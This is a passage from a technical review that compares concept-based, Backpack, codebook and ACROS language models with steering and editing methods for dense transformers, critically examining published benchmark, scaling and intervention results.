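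The final base model scored 1.148, less than the version in the short experiment. Nearly all of its mid-training came after the steering phases, so some of what it had learned about injected vectors may have faded, though the data also differed. Its score is also slightly below the 1.156 from prompting the weaker pretrained model. Madsen and colleagues did not repeat the prompting test on the final model, where prompting may well have improved too. With the harmonic mean taken for each text before averaging, the final model scored only 0.963, up from 0.843 after pretraining, so many texts still scored high on one measure and low on the other.

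The choice of judge may favour the model. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B rated the texts, and it also wrote the tags from which Atlas built its concepts. It may therefore rate a concept as present where a person would not, although this would help the prompted texts too. The averages also don't separate concepts that appeared in the steering phases from ones that did not, so it is unclear whether the model learned to respond to injected vectors in general.

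Guide Labs also trained a chat version of the model, which is the version most people would use. Guide Labs left the steering losses out of its instruction tuning, and Madsen and colleagues report general benchmarks and concept measures for it but no steering scores. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* found that instruction tuning makes dense models resistant to steering, so steering needs to be tested separately on the chat version.

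### Harmful requests and medical triage

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a test of Steerling-8B on harmful requests about topics such as weapons and self-harm. The base model gave a harmful answer to 80% of them. The company then tried two interventions. One suppressed the concepts that were active in a harmful answer. The other recorded the concept activations for the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposed them on the model when it answered. These interventions reduced harmful answers to 29%, a better result than Guide Labs got by finetuning a LLaMA-8B model on 10,000 corrective examples.

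The comparison changes the underlying model as well as the method, so it can't show that concepts work better than finetuning. The post also gives no results for harmless requests. If a user applies the refusal activations to every request, the model will probably refuse harmless ones too. If a separate program first picks out the harmful requests, that program could print the refusal itself.

The only outside evaluation found for this report was less favourable. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to judge whether patients' messages described a medical hazard. They then tried to make each model detect the hazards it had missed. For Steerling-8B, they overrode the activations of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. For Qwen, a dense transformer, they built a steering vector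 from the difference between its activations for detected and missed hazards.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, steering vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, steering vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

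The result of setting the hazard concepts to zero looks more like chance than a real effect, although Basu and colleagues call this the best of their concept interventions at fixed levels. Switching off concepts related to a hazard should not help a model notice it, and random concepts did about as well. Steerling-8B had detected 36% of these hazards before any intervention. If it had answered every question again at random with the same detection rate, it would have corrected about 36% of its misses and lost about 64% of its correct detections. Both rows for Steerling-8B are fairly close to these figures. Also, 99.92% of the concept activations were already below 0.01, so setting 20 of them to zero can hardly have changed the logits. Random sampling during generation, which the baseline runs used, probably accounts for many of the changed answers.

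This test provides little evidence about the steering method of Madsen and colleagues, because Basu and colleagues changed activations in the concept module instead of injecting vectors into earlier layers. Steerling-8B was also a poor candidate for the task. The version Guide Labs had released was a base model without instruction tuning, and it flagged 24% of the harmless cases written by the same physician, compared with 36% of the hazards.

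Qwen's result at strength 10 is better, but it probably overstates what steering can do. Basu and colleagues tested the vector on the same cases they used to build it. The counts also cover only real hazards, so a vector that made Qwen raise the alarm more often, whether or not there was a hazard, would correct many misses and lose few detections, but it would also send more healthy patients to hospital. The study shows that overriding named concepts in Steerling-8B is not a dependable way to correct its answers. It can't show which architecture is easier to steer, because the models, their training and the interventions all differ.

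### Would a dense model gain as much?

Madsen and colleagues argue that their concept vectors suit steering better than vectors extracted from a finished dense model. Their steering results don't include an extracted vector, so they haven't tested this claim. A simple first test would be to compute a difference-in-means vector for each concept in Steerling-8B itself and compare it with $K_c$. Small models suitable for comparing the architectures already exist, because Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module on the same data to study how performance grows with size.

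The steering phases could also be added to the training of a dense transformer. The loss $L_{\text{express}}$ uses only the model's logits, so it needs no concept module. $L_{\text{respond}}$ needs a concept detector, which could be a linear classifier on the activations. The token-level labels would work for either kind of model. If a dense transformer improved as much as Steerling-8B did, the improvement would be due to the training rather than the architecture.

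A related experiment suggests that training a model with a vector does not ensure that adding the vector later will help. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into dense models while finetuning them. Each vector pointed from the activations for the model's own answer towards those for the reference answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained this way scored 64.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without a vector during the test, compared with 59.1% after ordinary finetuning. Adding the vector during the test as well lowered accuracy, even though the model had trained with it at every answer token. Chen and colleagues suggest that the vector had supplied the style of the reference answers during training, which left the weights to learn the rest.

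Chen and colleagues wanted more accurate answers and did not measure how well the models could be steered. Their training injected a vector into every answer, so the model never had to behave differently with a vector than without one. Steerling-8B's steering phases add the vector only where the text expresses the concept, and a loss rewards the model for reacting to the vector. That difference in training may matter more than the concept module.

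Others have left the dense model unchanged and trained the intervention to suit it. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes learning a steering vector's direction and strength together and applying it to only a few tokens of the prompt. On AxBench, this worked better than the usual vectors that act on the whole text. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to produce a steering vector from a written description. It did better than earlier activation steering methods, even on descriptions not seen in training. It also performed about as well as prompting, though not on unseen descriptions.

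A trained vector in a dense model is therefore the baseline that Steerling-8B needs to beat. Users can also train one for any concept, whereas Steerling-8B's named concepts come from a list that Guide Labs fixed before training. A user who wants a different concept has to search the unlabelled ones or use the methods for dense models.

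## What built-in editability costs, and adding it to a finished model

Steerling-8B's fixed list of concepts limits what its users can edit. Editable parts can also make a model worse at predicting text, because they use parameters that could have gone into more layers or because they restrict the information that one layer passes to the next. How much worse depends on whether the models being compared have equal parameters, depth or training compute.

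### Backpacks at equal size

Hewitt and colleagues matched a transformer's perplexity with a Backpack that had 46 million extra parameters. Skianis and colleagues instead kept the total at about 70 million parameters, so the sense vectors replaced six layers. They trained every model for 20,000 steps on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Perplexity | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
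| Transformer | 70.1M | 14 | 21.09 | |
| Original Backpack | 69.6M | 8 | 24.60 | 0.154 |
| Differential Backpack | 69.6M | 8 | 23.52 | 0.109 |
| Shallower transformer | 51M | 8 | 23.38 | 0.103 |

The differential Backpack's signed weights close 31% of the perplexity gap between the original Backpack and the larger transformer. A transformer with 51 million parameters still predicts text slightly better than either 70-million-parameter Backpack.

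In larger models, with about 350 million parameters and trained on web text, the transformer reached a perplexity of 18.02, the original Backpack 20.48 and the differential Backpack 19.96. The Backpacks' losses were 0.128 and 0.102 nats higher than the transformer's. Backpacks still do worse at this size, and signed weights help less than in the smaller models, though the change of training text may account for some of the difference. The original Backpack also trained 4% slower than the transformer, and the differential version 15% slower.

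Some abilities suffer more than others. At 70 million parameters, a linear classifier identified parts of speech with 85.9% accuracy from the transformer's activations and 81.5% from the differential Backpack's output. The two models did about equally well at judging whether sentences had similar meanings. Hewitt and colleagues had also found their Backpack weaker on grammar.

### Where the Backpack's cost comes from

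To find the source of the gap, Skianis and colleagues trained versions of the 70-million-parameter Backpack that differ in how they combine the sense vectors:

| Combination rule | Perplexity | Logits are an exact sum of senses |
|---|---|---|
| Each sense selects a single word | 31.58 | Yes |
| Non-negative weights (original) | 24.60 | Yes |
| Signed weights (differential) | 23.52 | Yes |
| Unrestricted weights | 26.67 | Yes |
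| Non-negative weights, then a non-linear network | 23.97 | No |
| Signed weights, then a non-linear network | 23.09 | No |

Adding a non-linear network after the sum improves the differential Backpack by 0.43 points, out of a total gap of 2.43:

$$\frac{23.52 - 23.09}{23.52 - 21.09} = \frac{0.43}{2.43} \approx 18\%$$

This is the share of the gap that Skianis and colleagues attribute to the linear output. They attribute the rest to lost depth, since cutting the transformer from 14 layers to 8 raises its perplexity by 2.29 points. These two costs add up to more than 2.43 because the sense vectors also help a little. With the non-linear network, the Backpack beats the 8-layer transformer by 0.29 points, so the full account is

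$$2.29 + 0.43 - 0.29 = 2.43$$

for fewer layers, the linear output and the contribution of the sense vectors.

The 18% depends on which non-linear network was added, and a better one might have recovered more. Unrestricted weights did worse than signed ones even though they can take any value, so these perplexities also reflect how easily training finds good weights under each rule. The depth explanation is based on the smallest models because the experiment includes a shallower transformer only at that size. The Backpack had 43% fewer layers than the transformer in the small model and only 25% fewer at 350 million parameters, but the differential version's extra loss hardly fell.

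The result is still encouraging for editors, because the linear output, which makes the effect of a sense edit predictable, seems to add little overhead. Most of the overhead comes from giving every word its own set of senses. Skianis and colleagues suggest trying one large dictionary shared by the whole vocabulary, which might reduce it. But correcting a shared vector could affect many words instead of one.

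### Codebooks and the information they discard

A codebook model keeps all its layers but limits what passes through them. Tamkin and colleagues finetuned a 410-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia text with and without codebooks, and compared the results with a smaller transformer finetuned on the same text:

| Model | Loss (nats) | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
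| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, 100 codes per feed-forward layer | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, feed-forward layers split into 16 groups of 64 codes | 2.57 | 48.5% |

With eight codes per head, the loss rises by 0.33 nats, which cancels the advantage of having 410 million parameters instead of 160 million. With 64 codes, each head can pass on about 550 bits instead of 91, and the loss rises by only 0.14 nats.

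More codes could also make the model harder to edit. The topic-steering tests used eight codes per head, so replacing one changed an eighth of the selection. Replacing one code in 64 would probably have less effect, but the tests did not cover the 64-code model. Feed-forward codebooks raise a similar problem. Swapping their codes gave the best control in the finite-state experiment, but in the language model they caused the largest loss unless Tamkin and colleagues split them into groups.

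Codebooks also slow generation, because the model has to search thousands of codes for every head. The 410-million-parameter model produced 7.2 tokens per second with a fast search method and 4.6 without one, compared with 14.8 for the ordinary transformer.

### What Steerling-8B's scaling results show

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without a concept module and fitted the lowest loss reachable with compute $C$ as

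$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

They conclude that the module adds a small, fixed offset that does not grow over three orders of magnitude of compute. The offset is a change in the exponent $\alpha$, from −0.060 to −0.070 in models that predict the next token and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. A fixed change in an exponent doesn't mean a fixed gap in loss. For the next-token models, the ratio of the two losses changes by a factor of

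$$1000^{-0.010} \approx 0.93$$

for every thousandfold increase in compute, in favour of the model with concepts. Taken literally, that model would eventually predict better than the plain one.

Madsen and colleagues give a more likely explanation for the steeper slope. Every model has the same list of concepts, which puts the smallest models at a disadvantage. The module accounts for 89% of the parameters in a model built on a 10-million-parameter transformer, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The fits therefore show no sign of a growing penalty, but they don't establish how large the penalty is at 8 billion parameters.

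The evidence also covers a narrower range than the conclusion suggests. The listed compute budgets for the small models span a factor of about 50, and the budgets for models with and without concepts overlap over a factor of 10. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Extrapolation from the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, but its actual loss was 2.72. That error of 0.11 nats is as large as the differential Backpack's deficit at 70 million parameters, so the fit is too coarse to rule out a deficit of that size.

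### Steerling-8B against other open models

Madsen and colleagues benchmark Steerling-8B against open models that, by their count, were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The first column below is the base models' average score on seven tests, and the second is their average without the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and Math. The third is the chat versions' average score on six tests.

| Model | Base, all tests | Base, without mathematics | Chat version |
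|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 51.7 |

Across all seven tests combined, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other models but above LLaMA2 and DeepSeek. It leads those two only because of mathematics, and without the mathematics tests it comes last. Mid-training on text with more mathematics raised its GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.4%, while LLaMA2 and DeepSeek scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Its chat version scores 26% below the average of the listed chat models. The comparison leaves out programming, where the base model scored 8.5% on HumanEval and 11.0% on MBPP, two standard tests.

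These tables can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because the models also differ in compute, training data and, in most cases, how they generate text. Some of Steerling-8B's weakness came from a pretraining mistake unrelated to concepts. The training schedule masked too much of the text in the later stages, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Mid-training then raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%. A fair test would compare Steerling-8B with an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same text without the concept module.

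An experiment by Madsen and colleagues suggests that a stricter bottleneck would weaken a model more. They tried removing the residual in a smaller model, so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts, but the model's abilities suffered enough that they kept the residual.

### Adding senses to a frozen transformer

Building on a finished model avoids most of the training, but the model can still lose quality, as the codebook models and most CB-LLMs did. Cruz and Aji ran into a more severe version of this problem when they tried to turn SmolLM2-360M, a small English model, into a Backpack:

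| Version | Perplexity | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.1 | 31.6% |
| Backpack, continued training | 356.9 | 7.0% |
| Backpack, trained to imitate the original | 196.3 | 4.2% |
| Backpack, imitation with the transformer frozen | 236.9 | 12.5% |
| Original with an added sense pathway | 25.09 | 31.8% |

Cruz and Aji attribute the failure to the number of senses. The 32 most important directions in the original model's final activations capture 84.9% of the variance, and reaching 99% takes 697 directions. But each word has its own 32 senses, so the converted model has far more than 32 vectors available. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't prove conversion impossible. Backpacks trained from scratch also work well with 16 senses. The difficulty seems to be making sense vectors reproduce activations that developed without them.

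Their alternative, called ACROS, leaves the transformer's prediction in place and adds the senses to it. If $B$ is the frozen model's final activation at one position, the new activation is

$$H = B + g\sum_{k}\sum_{j} C_{kj}\,E_{kj}$$

where $E_{kj}$ is sense $k$ of the word at position $j$, $C_{kj}$ is its weight in this context and $g$ is a single number, the gate, that scales the whole pathway. The gate starts at zero, so the model begins as an exact copy of the original. Training on 10.5 billion tokens then adjusts the gate, the senses and their weights. It combines the ordinary loss with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions and another that keeps the senses of a word distinct.

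ACROS adds 131 million parameters to the original model's 362 million. Processing a text takes 3% to 6% longer on a GPU, but the published code lacks a standard technique for speeding up generation.

ACROS keeps its abilities partly because it hardly uses the senses. The gate settled at a magnitude of 0.05, and at 0.02 in a 1.7-billion-parameter version. This limits what an editor can remove. Setting every sense of "nurse" to zero in a Backpack removes everything that word contributes directly to the logits, but in ACROS it removes only what the new pathway added and leaves the frozen transformer's gender bias in place. An editor could still counteract the bias with a sense that shifts the logits in the opposite direction.

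### What the edits to added senses achieved

Cruz and Aji tested 5,161 edits on prompts that ask for a substitute for a word, such as "story" or "piece" for "article". Each edit multiplied one sense of the word by 1.2, and succeeded if it made the substitutes people had suggested more likely overall.

| How the sense was chosen | Successful edits | Average rise in log-probability | KL divergence |
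|---|---|---|---|
| With access to the human answers | 100.0% | 0.00164 | 0.00000057 |
| From the model's own top predictions | 89.8% | 0.00111 | 0.00000071 |
| At random | 50.6% | −0.00001 | 0.00000011 |

The 100% is close to guaranteed. If each of 32 senses is as likely to help as to hurt, a search that uses the answers will almost always find one that helps. The 89.8% is better evidence that the senses carry meaning, because that method chooses without using the human answers.

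The effects are tiny. A rise of 0.00164 in log-probability increases the probability of a group of substitutes from 5% to 5.008%. If the effect kept growing in proportion, doubling that probability would require multiplying the sense by about 85 instead of 1.2. Cruz and Aji did not report edits that strong.

As a comparison, they searched for the single number in the dense model's activations whose change helped the substitutes most. These edits were 6.2 times as strong but caused 31 times the KL divergence, and Cruz and Aji conclude that the senses give cleaner control. The difference in strength explains this result, however. If a small edit changes the logits by $\delta$, then

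$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(\delta)$$

so reducing an edit by a factor of 6.2 reduces its KL divergence by a factor of about 39. At equal effect, the dense edits would have a divergence of about 0.00000046, slightly below the 0.00000057 of the sense edits. The experiment therefore doesn't show that added senses cause fewer side effects than dense activations. Their advantage is that each one belongs to a particular word and an editor can read it.

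Skianis and colleagues tried to get senses from a finished transformer without further training. Each attention head multiplies a word's embedding by fixed matrices, and the resulting vector depends only on the word, so they treated it as one of the word's senses. They checked how well similarities between these vectors matched human judgements of word similarity. On the WordSim-353 test, the best sense reached a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.73 for the best sense of a trained differential Backpack. The best sense in ACROS, which used a different model, scored 0.49. Neither way of adding senses to a finished transformer has matched training them from the start.

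The ACROS experiments do not test fact correction, gender bias or toxicity. A natural next test would be sense finetuning, which would train corrections into the ACROS senses. This would work much like using an edited Backpack to correct GPT-J, but without a second model.

### Choosing a method by access

The methods an editor can use depend on how much of the model they control:

| Access | Using readable parts | Using a dense transformer |
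|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Backpack, Steerling-style concept model | Dense model with steering included in training |
| Changing the weights of a finished model | Codebooks, CB-LLM, ACROS, sense finetuning of an existing Backpack | MEMIT and its successors, LoRA, DAMA, ProFS |
| Changing activations during generation | Senses, codes or concept neurons of an existing model | Steering vectors |
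| Changing logits only | Edited Backpack run alongside the model | Fixed offset per word |
| Writing prompts only | None | Instructions, facts placed in the prompt |

Training from scratch makes most sense for a developer who needs to trace predictions to readable parts or confine edits to particular words. It also takes by far the most compute. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours and required concept labels for more than a trillion tokens, while adding ACROS to the much smaller SmolLM2-360M took 130 GPU-hours. A developer who mainly wants a steerable model could first try adding Steerling's steering phases to the training of a dense model.

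Someone who can only finetune should count the damage from converting the model as well as from each edit. The loosest degradation bound that Hewitt and colleagues used, 0.001, would allow the 410-million-parameter Wikipedia model's loss to rise by 0.0024 nats. Converting it to a codebook model with eight codes per head raises the loss by about 137 times that amount before any edits. The conversion happens only once, so it could be worthwhile for someone who plans many interventions. For a list of factual corrections, MEMIT with marked subjects, one of its newer successors or LoRA is a more sensible first choice. DAMA is an option for gender bias, if the editor also checks words such as "actress".

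For someone who can intervene in a dense chat model only during generation, a prompt is a better first choice than a steering vector for introducing a topic. Steering is more promising for keeping something out. Users who can adjust the logits but not the activations can still reduce toxicity by adding a fixed offset to each word's logit. Users who can only write prompts can't use a model's senses, codes or concept neurons unless the provider offers controls for them.
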